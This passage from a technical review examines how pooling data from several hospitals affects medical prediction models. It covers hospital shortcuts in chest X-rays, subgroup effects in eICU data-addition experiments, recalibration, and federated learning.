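The obvious remedy is to make the disease equally common at both hospitals before training. Compton and colleagues did this by discarding images without the disease from the hospital with the lower rate. For pneumonia, this would mean dropping about 91,000 of the 113,000 NIH images to raise the rate to Boston's 6.82%.

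| Effect of pooling without balancing | Settings | Balancing improved on plain pooling | Balancing made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered worst-group accuracy | 47 | 45 | 2 |
| Raised worst-group accuracy | 61 | 35 | 26 |

Balancing nearly always helped where pooling had done harm, but training on the balanced pair of hospitals beat training on the single hospital in only 33 of those 45 settings. In the other 12, it would still have been better to leave the second hospital out. Across all 108 settings, the balanced pair did worse than the single hospital in about 19%, compared with 43% for plain pooling.

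The benefit was greatest where the disease rates differed most. This fits the shortcut explanation but doesn't prove it, because discarding healthy patients also raises the overall disease rate in the merged data, which in turn raises the predicted risks.

Balancing can fail partly because it loses data. When the researchers compared balanced and unbalanced datasets of the same size, balancing did harm in 16% of settings, down from about a quarter when the sizes were not matched.

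The other reason is that the hospital can still be informative in combination with the rest of the image, even though balancing ensures that it no longer predicts the disease on its own. Suppose two hospitals supply 1,000 images each, and 10% of the patients at each hospital have the disease. The disease makes the lungs one step brighter on the image, and the second hospital's scanner makes every image one step brighter.

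| | Healthy patients | Patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital | Brightness 1 (900 images) | Brightness 2 (100 images) |
| Second hospital | Brightness 2 (900 images) | Brightness 3 (100 images) |

Only 100 of the 1,000 images with brightness 2 show the disease. A model that cannot tell the hospitals apart will classify all 1,000 as healthy and miss every sick patient at the first hospital. A model that recognises the hospital can classify everyone correctly, so training still favours recognising the hospital. The model then makes mistakes whenever it misidentifies the hospital.

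Compton and colleagues base their explanation on a theoretical result by Puli and colleagues, who showed that balancing can fail when the hospital cannot be identified perfectly from the image. Compton and colleagues' experiments offer some support for this explanation. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung, and the features of the atelectasis models predicted the hospital least accurately (93% compared with 99%).

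### How far the results reach

Different choices during training might remove some of the harm. Compton and colleagues kept the version of each model with the best average score on validation images, regardless of how it did at each hospital. *MEDFAIR* found that choosing a model by its results for the worst-served group improves those results, and a developer who knows which hospital each image came from could choose by the worst-served hospital in the same way. Compton and colleagues used the same procedure for single-hospital and pooled models so that only the data differed, which makes the comparison fair but does not show the best that pooling can achieve.

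They also tested only one way of balancing, which was to discard images. Reweighting (described for patient groups in the section on controlled experiments) would keep all the images, although the paper cites evidence that it usually performs about as well as discarding some.

Merging only two hospitals may be close to the worst case, because a model can use a single visual difference to tell the hospital with the high disease rate from the one with the low rate. With fifty hospitals, it would have to learn many hospitals' appearances and disease rates to gain as much. These experiments don't show how fast the problem shrinks as hospitals are added, or whether it does. The results also cover only chest X-rays. Compton and colleagues expect the same problem wherever a model can recognise the hospital from its data, and mention earlier work in which a model could do so from hip X-rays.

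The hospitals' labels also came from different programs that processed radiologists' reports, some of which were in Spanish. If two hospitals would label the same X-ray differently, a model that recognises the hospital will match the recorded labels more closely without being any better at finding disease.

### Scanners, views and text on the image

A model can recognise a hospital from its scanners and from many other things. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists shortcuts that earlier studies found in medical images, including the make of MRI scanner, the letters that mark the left or right side of an X-ray, and the ink that surgeons draw on the skin around a mole. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), which describes a competition in classifying chest X-rays, reports that the PadChest and NIH test images differed in disease rates, patient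 position, resolution and brightness. Any of these differences could cause a drop in performance from one hospital to the other.

*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) used the same four collections as Compton and colleagues, but removed one of these differences by including only images taken with the beam passing from back to front. A network still identified the correct collection for 90% of the CheXpert images and at least 99.9% of the images from each of the other three. Beam direction therefore cannot fully explain how the network tells the collections apart. The researchers suggest scanners, image processing and printed text as likely sources of the remaining differences.

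They also trained disease models on one collection at a time and tested them on the others. A DenseNet trained on MIMIC-CXR had an AUROC of 0.88 on that collection but 0.50 on CheXpert, no better than guessing. Performance does not always drop this much between the two hospitals. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) trained a similar network on MIMIC-CXR, and its AUROC fell only from 0.76 to 0.74 on CheXpert. The two teams used different labels and prepared the images differently, so shortcuts may not explain the larger drop.

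Pathology laboratories stain tissue before they scan it, and the colours vary between laboratories. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (2021) examined slides from many hospitals in the Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive. Neural networks could identify the hospital a slide came from even after the researchers had standardised the colours. Models were less accurate at predicting several outcomes, such as survival without progression in some cancers, when they were tested on slides from hospitals that had supplied no training slides. Accuracy did not drop in this way for most features with a clear basis in the tissue, such as tumour grade.

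Large pretrained pathology models still had this problem. The ones tested in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) grouped slides more by medical centre than by tissue or cancer type, and the slides they misclassified tended to resemble slides of another cancer from the same centre. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), further training to ignore differences in stain and scanner made every model rely less on the centre, though its features separated tissue types slightly less well.

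### When the hospital coincides with ethnicity

A hospital shortcut becomes a problem for an ethnic group if the group's patients are unevenly spread across the hospitals. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) examined this in models trained on six merged chest X-ray collections. Only two of the collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, record race. All 552 Hispanic test patients came from MIMIC-CXR, as did 75% of the Black patients, while 77% of the Asian patients came from CheXpert.

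The researchers built 117 models, one for each pairing of nine pretrained image networks with 13 findings. Each model used a single threshold for all patients. For each model, they compared the racial groups with the most and fewest false alarms.

| Test patients | Median gap in false alarms per 100 images without the finding | Gap expected by chance | Models with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
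| All hospitals | 21 | 3 | 117 of 117 |
| MIMIC-CXR only | 12 | 4 | 107 of 117 |
| CheXpert only | 6 | 3 | 54 of 117 |

Much of the gap in the merged data therefore came from differences between hospitals. One of the models for pneumothorax raised a false alarm for 34 in 100 Asian patients and 11 in 100 Hispanic patients. Pneumothorax is about twice as common in CheXpert, where most of the Asian patients were treated, as in MIMIC-CXR, so a model that used the hospital as a shortcut would raise more false alarms for Asian patients. Lotfinia and colleagues did not test whether this shortcut caused the gap.

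Groups with fewer false alarms tended to have more missed disease, which again suggests that the shared threshold contributes to the gaps that remain within each hospital. Pretraining the image networks on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial category did not reduce these gaps. The researchers recommend reporting each hospital's results separately and checking the threshold before retraining a model.

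Their results for AUROC are less clear. The difference between racial groups was significant in 40 models over all patients and in none within either hospital. This does not establish that the hospitals explained the difference, because its median was 0.06 both over all patients and within MIMIC-CXR, where the test had fewer patients and could typically detect only differences above about 0.08.

Hospital practice may also help models recognise race. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022) reported that networks could identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99 even among people of similar body-mass index. *RadDiff* (2026) compared X-rays of patients whom a model had confidently classified as White or Asian, using a program that describes differences between sets of images. The descriptions for the White group mentioned implanted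 ports for drugs and the position of breathing tubes, which reflect treatment more than anatomy. Hospital practice is therefore a plausible clue, but finding these devices associated with one group does not show that the model used them.

Sutariya and Petersen tried to remove such clues by cropping X-rays to the lungs or blacking out everything else. They measured how well a classifier could identify race from the features of a disease model trained on MIMIC-CXR. On CheXpert images, the classifier's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.59 with cropping and to 0.57 with blacking out. Cropping barely affected disease detection, while blacking out reduced the disease model's AUROC from 0.74 to 0.70. The average difference in disease AUROC between racial groups shrank slightly with cropping, from 0.078 to 0.068, but was almost unchanged with blacking out, at 0.079, even though blacking out removed more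 information about race.

Models could still recognise race even if hospitals used identical equipment. In *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.3 million tissue slides from 257,322 patients of Mount Sinai in New York, which stains and scans its slides centrally. Models could identify race to some extent, with an average AUROC of 0.66 across 25 organs, ranging from 0.53 for the pancreas to 0.79 for skin. Comparing only patients with similar diagnoses lowered the average by 0.01. Skin pigment could explain part of the result for skin, but so could differences in which patients doctors choose to biopsy.

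## Adding intensive-care records from other hospitals: which groups gain and which lose

The pooling experiments on chest X-rays compared patients by hospital and disease, so they could not show how merging data affects different ethnic groups. Intensive-care records allow that comparison because eICU covers many hospitals in one format and lists most patients' ethnicity. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) used eICU to study whether a hospital short of records should add another hospital's, and if so, whose.

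### More records, but less similar patients

Added records reduce variance, the part of the error that comes from having a small sample. They can also make the training data less like the patients the model will serve. In an invented example, a hospital estimates the death rate in an ethnic group whose true rate is 10%. It adds 1,000 patients of the same group from a second hospital, where the group's death rate is 12% or 20%. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error of the estimate, in percentage points.

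| The group's patients at the first hospital | First hospital alone | With 1,000 patients at 12% | With 1,000 patients at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4.7 | 2.2 | 9.7 |
| 1,400 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 4.2 |

If the second hospital is similar, the small group gains and the large group loses slightly. The small group gains because an estimate from its own 40 patients is so rough that a slightly wrong estimate from 1,040 patients is better. If the second hospital is very different, both groups lose, and the small group loses more because outside patients now make up 96% of its data.

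Shen and colleagues describe the move away from the target patients with a divergence, a number that is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. In their example, a developer has a small source that resembles the test patients and a large source that does not, and uses up the small one first. Write n₁ for the size of the small source, and d₁ and d₂ for the two sources' divergences from the test patients. If divergences averaged like ordinary numbers, a training set of n patients (with n larger than n₁) would have the divergence

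d(n) = (n₁/n) × d₁ + (1 − n₁/n) × d₂.

If the first 1,500 patients (n₁) have a divergence of 0.1 (d₁) and the added patients have a divergence of 0.5 (d₂), the divergence of the combined data rises from 0.1 to 0.3 at 3,000 patients and 0.4 at 6,000.

Real divergences usually do not average in this way. For a family called f-divergences, the divergence of a mixture is at most the weighted average of the divergences of its parts. Write c for the shortfall. Lemma 1 in the paper gives a condition under which a new source k still moves the training data away from the test patients:

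d_k − c × n/n_k ≥ d_new.

Here d_k is the new source's divergence, n_k its size, n the total number of patients after the addition, and d_new the divergence of the merged data. If the condition holds, d_new is at least as large as d_old, the divergence before the addition. To see why, let a = n_k/n be the new source's share. The older sources' part of the weighted average is at least (1 − a)d_old, so

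(1 − a)d_old ≤ d_new + c − a × d_k.

Under the condition, c − a × d_k is at most −a × d_new. The right-hand side is then at most (1 − a)d_new, so d_old ≤ d_new. The condition requires the new source to be further from the test patients than the merged data are, by a margin that grows as the source gets smaller.

The lemma's condition depends only on divergence and does not account for the benefit of having more patients. A larger divergence raises an upper limit on the model's error, but not necessarily the error itself. The lemma therefore explains how extra data can do harm, but a developer cannot use it to predict whether a particular addition will.

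A non-medical experiment in the same paper shows both effects. The researchers predicted people's income level from census data, starting with 4,000 people from South Dakota and adding 12,000 from California. For four of the five model types, accuracy among South Dakotans fell by 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points. But accuracy on a test set drawn from both states rose (from 76.8% to 78.4% for logistic regression).

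### Twelve hospitals with 1,500 training patients each

For the medical experiments, Shen and colleagues used the 12 eICU hospitals with more than 2,000 stays, whose ethnic make-up appears in the section on datasets. They used 1,500 patients from each hospital to train models to predict death, and 400 to test them. They compared logistic regression, gradient-boosted trees and an LSTM, a neural network that processes a patient's measurements in chronological order. They ran each experiment on 25 splits of the data and trained more than 28,000 models in all.

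The researchers first replaced a hospital's own training patients with another hospital's. This usually lowered the AUROC. At hospital 338, for example, training on hospital 199's patients lowered it by 0.04. Among the exceptions was hospital 73, where a logistic regression trained on hospital 199's patients had an AUROC 0.06 higher than one trained on hospital 73's own. A likely reason is that only 1.9% of hospital 73's patients died, compared with 5% to 10% elsewhere. Its 1,500 training patients would include about 29 deaths, while hospital 199's would include at least 75.

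The researchers then added a second hospital's records to the first hospital's. Adding records from hospital 443 raised the AUROC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. Hospitals whose records were good substitutes for the first hospital's also tended to be good additions (a correlation of 0.47).

It is not clear that ethnicity explains the contrast, although hospitals 443 and 243 both treat many Black patients and hospital 420 treats few. Differences in age, sex, ethnicity or death rates between two hospitals did not significantly predict how well a model would transfer from one to the other. The difference in ethnic make-up came closest to significance, with a p-value of 0.05.

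### Measuring similarity with a classifier

Shen and colleagues therefore compared the records themselves. They trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a record came from the outside hospital rather than the hospital that will use the model. The similarity score is the average of this probability over the outside hospital's records. Despite its name, it is higher when the hospitals are less similar. It is about 0.5 when their records look alike, because the classifier can do no better than chance, and close to 1 when they are easy to tell apart.

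The same classifier can estimate the Kullback–Leibler divergence, one of the f-divergences. If s(x) is 0.8, a record like x is 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as common at the outside hospital, and averaging the logarithm of this ratio gives the divergence. The plain average of s(x) predicted losses best.

Even so, the score predicted the change in AUROC only weakly. The correlation over all pairs of hospitals was −0.30, so the score accounts for about 9% of the variation. Leaving the outcome out of the records made almost no difference. The researchers did not fill in missing values, which is a weakness because a classifier can easily recognise a hospital that never records a certain blood test, even if that test matters little for predicting death.

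The score needs few records. Scores based on 50 patients had a correlation of 0.955 with scores based on 2,000, so two hospitals could exchange a small sample before negotiating over the rest.

The researchers used the score to choose three hospitals to add to hospital 199's own data:

| Training data | AUROC at hospital 199 |
|---|---|
| Hospital 199 alone | 0.842 |
| With the three most similar hospitals | 0.855 |
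| With a mixture of the other hospitals | 0.842 |
| With the three least similar hospitals | 0.826 |

(One sentence in the paper attributes both the gain and the loss to the "worst" three hospitals. This is a misprint, and the 0.855 belongs to the most similar three.)

These differences are small. With a test set of 400 patients and 30 deaths, an AUROC of 0.842 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.09. Comparing models on the same patients and averaging over many splits estimates the differences more precisely than that, but all the patients still come from one hospital. Adding data from the most similar hospitals also worked better than adding data from the least similar ones at hospital 443, the only other hospital for which the paper reports this test. The gap remained there when the researchers used only 1,000 or 1,200 patients per hospital.

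The effect also depended on the model type. Adding data from even the three least similar hospitals slightly improved the LSTM's results at hospital 443, perhaps because neural networks need more data.

By the similarity score, hospitals 300, 458 and 167 were the three most similar both to hospital 199, where 2% of stays are by Black patients, and to hospital 443, where 53% are. Yet hospital 443 was among the three least similar to hospital 199. The score may partly identify hospitals with typical records, which would suit many partners, rather than the best match for each one. Developers can't use it to find hospitals with patients from the group they are worried about.

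### Results for the worst-served ethnic group

The same additions had opposite effects on the worst-served ethnic group. The table shows the effect of adding records from the three most similar hospitals. The paper reports the worst-served group's accuracy and the gap between it and the best-served group, and the table adds the two to give the best-served group's accuracy.

| | Worst-served group | Best-served group | Gap |
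|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 443, before | 58.3% | 91.2% | 32.9 points |
| Hospital 443, after | 83.3% | 88.3% | 5.0 points |
| Hospital 199, before | 75.0% | 94.8% | 19.8 points |
| Hospital 199, after | 50.0% | 94.8% | 44.8 points |

At hospital 199, then, the addition that raised the overall AUROC appears to have cost the worst-served group a third of its correct predictions. This would be alarming if the group were large. But only 42 of the hospital's 2,529 stays are by Black patients, so a test set of 400 contains about

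400 × 42/2,529 = 6.6,

or seven Black patients. It would also contain about eight patients in the "Other" group and usually no Asian patients or one. With seven patients, each error changes the accuracy by 14 points. If a model is right for 75% of such patients in the long run, a test on seven of them will give 57% or less about one time in four. Repeating the split does not help much, because the hospital still has only 42 such stays.

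The encouraging result from hospital 443 has the same weakness. Its figures, 58.3% and 83.3%, equal 7/12 and 10/12, which would fit a group of about a dozen patients. A test set there would contain about 13 patients classed as "Other" and about 210 Black patients, so the group cannot be Black patients. Shen and colleagues attribute the result at hospital 199 to small samples. Together, the two hospitals' results show that a better average does not guarantee a better result for every group, but they cannot show which groups gain.

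### Choosing hospitals for one group's sake

Tan and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier paper, focused on the subgroups. They used the same 12 hospitals and three model types. For each hospital, they trained a baseline model on 1,000 of its patients and tested it on 400. They then added 1,000 patients from another hospital or, as a control, another 1,000 from the same one. In another experiment, they added only patients from one ethnic group, up to 1,000.

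At hospital 458, adding any other hospital's records to a logistic regression's training data raised accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but almost always lowered it for "Other" patients. At hospital 167, every addition improved the overall AUROC but worsened it for Black patients. At hospital 420, even adding records from more of its own patients sometimes made predictions worse for Black and "Other" patients.

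Such uniform results look more convincing than they are, because every addition at a hospital is compared with the same baseline. Hospital 458 would have about 21 "Other" patients in a test set of 400. If the baseline happened to do well on them, every addition would seem to do harm. At hospital 167, the test set would contain about 29 Black patients, perhaps two or three of whom died. An AUROC based on so few deaths can change greatly when one patient changes rank.

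Tan and colleagues tested three rules that a developer might use to help a particular group:

- Add the hospital where the group makes up the largest share of patients.
- Add the hospital with the most patients from the group.
- Add the hospital whose patients from the group are most similar to the group's patients at the target hospital, by the similarity score.

For logistic regression and boosted trees, none of the three predicted which additions would improve the group's accuracy. For the LSTM, all three predicted this for Black patients, but not for the other groups. The target hospital seemed to matter more than the source. Accuracy generally improved with any addition for patients at hospitals 443 and 252, but improved little or fell for those at hospitals 199 and 73.

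The first rule's failure is consistent with Alloula and colleagues' finding that a group's share of the data is often unimportant in medical imaging. The second rule's failure is more surprising, because statistical theory implies that a group's error falls as its numbers grow. But that result assumes that the new patients come from the same population. The test groups may also have been too small to reveal a modest gain, and in data this noisy, a rule that is useful on average can still show no significant correlation.

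Adding only one group's patients can also make differences between hospitals look like differences between groups. If a developer adds 1,000 Black patients from hospital 443 to the data of hospital 199, nearly all the Black patients in the merged data come from hospital 443. If the model includes ethnicity as a predictor, its estimated effect of being Black could then reflect hospital 443's treatment, recording habits and death rate.

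*Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) reports an extreme case of such selective addition. A model trained on one breast-screening collection had an AUROC of 0.737. Adding only abnormal cases lowered it to 0.644 when they came from a second collection, 0.640 when they came from a third, and 0.620 when they came from both. Because every added image was abnormal, a model could learn to recognise the source instead of the disease.

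Tan and colleagues repeated their analysis on MIMIC-IV, treating emergency, elective and urgent admissions as three sources. Most changes in accuracy were below one percentage point. The largest was a 4.2-point fall for one group of urgent patients after emergency patients were added. This fall is listed under Black patients in one table and Asian patients in another, so one table must be mislabelled. The result would be unreliable for either group, because the data include only 17 urgent admissions of Black patients and 12 of Asian patients.

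### Mean discrepancy

Tan and colleagues reject the three rules and propose a fourth, based on whether the model predicts the right number of deaths in a group. They define the mean discrepancy as the absolute difference between the share of patients the model predicts will die and the share who do die.

In a group of N patients, let FP be the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed deaths. Each false alarm adds one to the predicted deaths and each missed death removes one, so

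mean discrepancy = |FP − FN|/N ≤ (FP + FN)/N = 1 − accuracy.

For example, a model that makes 4 false alarms and misses 10 deaths among 100 patients has a mean discrepancy of 6% and an accuracy of 86%. A model with a mean discrepancy of 20% cannot be more than 80% accurate.

In the experiments, groups with a larger mean discrepancy had lower accuracy. For all groups except White patients, additions that reduced the discrepancy also tended to raise accuracy. Tan and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the discrepancy helps determine the effect of added data, but part of the correlation follows from the definitions. If a model's errors are all missed deaths or all false alarms, the discrepancy equals the error rate, so its correlation with accuracy is −1 whatever data the developer adds. The correlation is close to −1 whenever one kind of error is much more common than the other.

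A low discrepancy does not ensure good predictions either. If a model gives ten false alarms and misses ten deaths among 100 patients, its discrepancy is zero but its accuracy is only 80%.

The proposed rule is to add the source that most reduces the group's mean discrepancy. To apply it, a developer has to train a model with each candidate source and know the outcomes of the group's patients at the target hospital. With those, the developer can compare the models' accuracy directly. The developer would also need a second set of patients to evaluate the chosen model, because the best of eleven candidates will look good partly by chance. A hospital with 42 stays by Black patients hardly has enough for one such set.

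### Recalibration after adding data

If the added records make predicted risks too high or too low, recalibration might correct them without changing the training data. Tan and colleagues used isotonic regression, which replaces each predicted risk with an observed rate without reversing the order of the patients. Suppose three equally large groups with low, medium and high predictions have death rates of 2%, 8% and 5%. The last two rates are in the wrong order, so the method assigns both groups their average, 6.5%.

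The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, after adding 1,000 patients from another source. For each group, it compares the best, median and worst choice of source.

| Group and choice of source | Without recalibration | With recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Black, best | +4.2 | +3.4 |
| Black, median | +0.6 | +1.5 |
| Black, worst | −4.1 | −5.9 |
| Other, best | +6.1 | +8.7 |
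| Other, median | +1.2 | +0.1 |
| Other, worst | −3.4 | −13.0 |
| White, best | +2.3 | +2.8 |
| White, median | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| White, worst | −3.4 | +1.2 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that combining added data with recalibration gives the best results on average and "better worst-case outcomes". Their figures support the claim about worst-case outcomes only for White patients. With recalibration, these outcomes were worse for Black patients and much worse for "Other" patients. The change for Black patients is within the stated uncertainty (±2.8 points without recalibration and ±4.3 with it), but the change for "Other" patients is probably too large to be noise.

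This may be because they recalibrated with a single curve for all patients, fitted to 200 patients from the same mixture of hospitals as the training data. At a death rate of 5% to 10%, those 200 would include only 10 to 20 deaths, mostly among White patients. About half of the 200 would come from the added hospital, so the curve would not fully correct the predictions for the target hospital. Recalibrating on the target hospital's own patients might work better, but small groups would still have little influence on a shared curve.

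*Multicenter validation and updating of the ELDER-ICU model* reports better results from recalibration. It tested a model that predicts death among intensive-care patients aged 65 or over at 12 centres in the United States, Austria, South Korea and China. Isotonic regression and a simpler method, Platt scaling, improved calibration across the centres. But recalibration does not improve the ranking of patients, and poor ranking was the larger problem at the South Korean and Chinese sites, where the AUROC was 0.753 and 0.698. Retraining raised those figures by 0.066 and 0.076. These results are for whole centres, so they do not contradict the losses that Tan and colleagues found in small ethnic groups.

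Tan and colleagues also argue that choosing the right source matters more than recalibrating. As evidence, they compare the best source without recalibration to the worst source with it. But they identified the best source from its test results, which a developer cannot do in advance, so the comparison exaggerates what choosing a source can achieve.

### From 2,000 patients to hundreds of thousands

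A model trained on 1,000 patients from each of two hospitals uses far less data than current multi-centre models. *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care* describes ICareFM, which was trained on 650,000 stays in the United States, Europe and China. With so many sources, one unusual hospital has little influence, and variance is a much smaller part of the average error.

Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, measured how the value of outside data changes with scale. They combined nine intensive-care databases covering 400,000 patients and predicted kidney injury, circulatory failure and two laboratory values. For each target database, they asked how many local patients a model trained only on local data would need to match one trained on the other databases.

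For five of the six main databases, the outside data were as useful as records from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients. A hospital with very few patients did best using the outside model unchanged, and one with more patients did best adjusting that model to its own records. Once a hospital had about 10,000 to 50,000 patients, the outside data added nothing. The outside data were much less useful to very different hospitals. For laboratory values at a Chinese children's hospital, they were only as useful as records from about 100 local patients.

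By this measure, the hospitals in the eICU experiments, with 1,000 or 1,500 training patients each, should gain from outside data. The losses that Shen, Tan and their colleagues found may therefore depend on adding only a few hospitals and training on the merged records without local adjustment. These losses are not evidence that a model trained on hundreds of thousands of patients would harm the same groups.

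However, large datasets bring diminishing returns. Londschien and colleagues cite a finding by ICareFM's developers that quadrupling the outside data helps about as much as doubling the local data. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in outside patients would help about as much as a tenfold increase in local ones.

In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) found similarly small gains for hospitals with plenty of data. They used 122,251 intensive-care stays from three US health systems and averaged results over 12 outcomes. Pooling the three systems' data raised the mean AUROC by 0.002 to 0.013, depending on the type of model, compared with training on all of a system's own data. For boosted trees, pooling slightly lowered the AUROC in two of the three systems. Models trained elsewhere were most useful to a system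 with few records, and local models generally caught up after several thousand records.

The effect of distance also depends on the model. When Burkhart and colleagues moved boosted trees to another health system, the AUROC fell by 0.079 on average. It fell by only 0.025 for their best model, a neural network that first learns to predict the next event in a patient's record. Distribution shift may therefore harm newer models less than the ones Shen and colleagues tested.

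Other studies disagree about whether pooling helps the average hospital but agree that it helps small ones. *Exploring the limits of localization* used data from 43,926 heart operations at 23 hospitals to predict kidney injury. Multi-centre models did better than local ones, and the hospitals with the fewest operations gained most. In *Multicenter comparative analysis of local and aggregated data training strategies*, a study of COVID-19 patients, local training was the best strategy overall, but three hospitals with small samples benefited from pooling. *Towards Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2024) found that pooling benefited small and medium-sized hospitals most.

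A small ethnic group within a large hospital might need outside data for the same reason a small hospital does, because there are few patients to learn from. If 2% of a hospital's 50,000 patients are Black, a model has only 1,000 Black patients to learn from. Records from other hospitals could improve predictions for them even if the average result stays the same, provided the features relate to the outcome in a similar way there. The need is probably smaller than at a hospital with 1,000 patients in total, because a model trained on all patients also learns from the other 49,000.

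These larger studies by Londschien, Burkhart and their colleagues compared hospitals, not ethnic groups, so they do not settle the question. No independent team appears to have repeated the subgroup experiments, and the two studies that report them share authors and use the same 12 hospitals. A stronger test would combine eICU's many hospitals with newer datasets and set aside several hundred deaths in each ethnic group for evaluation. At a death rate of 9%, 300 deaths among Black patients would require about 3,300 stays, which eICU could supply, but it has too few stays by Native American patients to reach the same number of deaths.

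## Federated learning and harmonisation: combining hospitals without sharing records

Pooling requires collecting all the records in one place, which is often impossible. *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia* (Jackson, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the obstacles in international HIV research. Shared collections require a lot of time and money, and privacy rules often restrict which data can cross borders. Clinics also record different things. Three of the six in the study did not routinely collect data on cancer. *Exploring the limits of localization* adds that ransomware attacks on health systems have increased concern about sharing data.

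Federated learning addresses the first two obstacles by training a shared model while each hospital keeps its own records. Harmonisation addresses part of the third by adjusting measurements so that data from different hospitals are comparable.

### Averaging models instead of merging records

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, developed the standard method, federated averaging, at Google for data on mobile phones. With hospitals in place of phones, it works as follows:

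1. A server sends every hospital the same model, which is a list of numerical weights.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own records for one or more passes.
3. Each hospital sends its new weights to the server, but no records.
4. The server averages the weights in proportion to patient numbers and sends out the result for the next round.

If hospital k has n_k of the n patients and returns the weights w_k, the new shared model is

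w = Σ (n_k/n) × w_k.

Models need to start from the same weights for averaging to work well. McMahan and colleagues got a poor result when they averaged two networks trained from different random starting weights, but when the two networks shared starting weights, the average was better than either network alone.

A hospital with 500 of the 50,000 patients has a weight of 1%. If training on its records raises a coefficient by 0.5 and training at the other hospitals doesn't change it, the shared coefficient rises by only 0.005. If most patients from a minority group are at that hospital, their records will barely change the shared model.

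Merging the records would not solve this, because those 500 patients would also supply 1% of the total error that training minimises. In fact, if every hospital takes a single training step on all its records before each averaging, the result is the same as a step on the merged data. Differences arise when hospitals take several steps, because each model then drifts towards the weights that suit local patients. A variant called FedProx limits this drift by having each hospital minimise

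local error + (μ/2) × (squared distance from the shared weights),

where a larger μ keeps the local model closer to the shared one. Another option is to give every hospital equal weight. That would help a minority concentrated in small hospitals but harm one treated mainly at a large hospital.

Federated learning does not guarantee privacy, because a model's weights can reveal something about the records it was trained on. McMahan and colleagues point out that an update to a simple word-count model can show exactly which words a person typed.

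### Twenty institutions and COVID-19

Twenty institutions on four continents used federated averaging in 2020 to train EXAM, a model that uses a chest X-ray, age, vital signs and laboratory results to predict how much oxygen support an emergency patient with COVID-19 symptoms will need. *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (Dayan, Roth and Zhong, 2021) describes this work, which used 16,148 cases, as the largest real-world study of federated learning in healthcare at the time.

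In predicting oxygen needs after 24 hours, models trained at a single institution had an average AUROC of 0.795 on that institution's own test patients and 0.667 across all the institutions. The federated model averaged 0.920. At three Massachusetts hospitals that had supplied no training data, it averaged 0.944.

The supplement to *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* lists between 24 and 2,994 cases per site. The three largest sites supplied 53% of the cases and the ten smallest 9%. Each site kept a fifth of its cases for testing, so the smallest would have had about five test patients. Averages over sites therefore depend partly on very small test sets.

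Dayan and colleagues did not train a model on merged records, so the study does not show how much accuracy the institutions lost by keeping their data apart. They compared results between institutions, not between ethnic groups. They also note that further analysis is limited because the data are not all in one place, and that at most sites they could not study why predictions were wrong. A federated network can therefore make it harder to find out which patients a model works poorly for.

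### Local, federated and pooled models since 2025

Several newer studies include the missing comparison with pooling. *Exploring the limits of localization* predicted kidney injury after heart surgery, and Jackson and colleagues predicted death within a year among people starting HIV treatment. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning for Predicting Successful Mechanical Ventilation Weaning* used five intensive-care databases to predict which patients could come off a ventilator. The table gives AUROCs for the best federated method in each study.

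| Study | Training data | Local | Federated | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Exploring the limits of localization* | 23 hospitals, 43,926 operations | 0.770 | 0.841 | 0.856 |
| Jackson and colleagues | 6 clinics, part of a cohort of 22,234 patients | 0.747 | 0.758 | 0.762 |
| *Cross-Silo Federated Learning for Predicting Successful Mechanical Ventilation Weaning* | 5 databases | 0.68 to 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.81 |

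In the first two studies, federated learning achieved most of the gain from pooling. The benefit for heart surgery was larger than the figures show, because the local average excludes five hospitals that had too few cases to train a local model. With pooled training, AUROC was above 0.80 at four of those five.

In the ventilator study, the federated model had a slightly lower AUROC than the average local model (0.74 versus 0.77). It is harder to compare with the pooled model, which reached 0.81, because the federated figure is an average over databases, while the pooled model was tested on all the databases mixed together. Mixing them can inflate the AUROC, as Zech and colleagues found for pneumonia.

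The benefit again depends on how many patients a site has. The Haitian clinic supplied 13,456 of the 22,234 HIV patients and gained almost nothing from the other clinics, while smaller clinics in Mexico and Honduras gained more. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) reports the same pattern among 17,022 patients at 21 Brazilian hospitals. Federated training raised the average AUROC by 0.06 for a neural network but only 0.002 for logistic regression, which needs less data. The clearest gains were at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. At most hospitals the 95% interval for the gain included zero, and at one the neural network's AUROC fell by 0.09.

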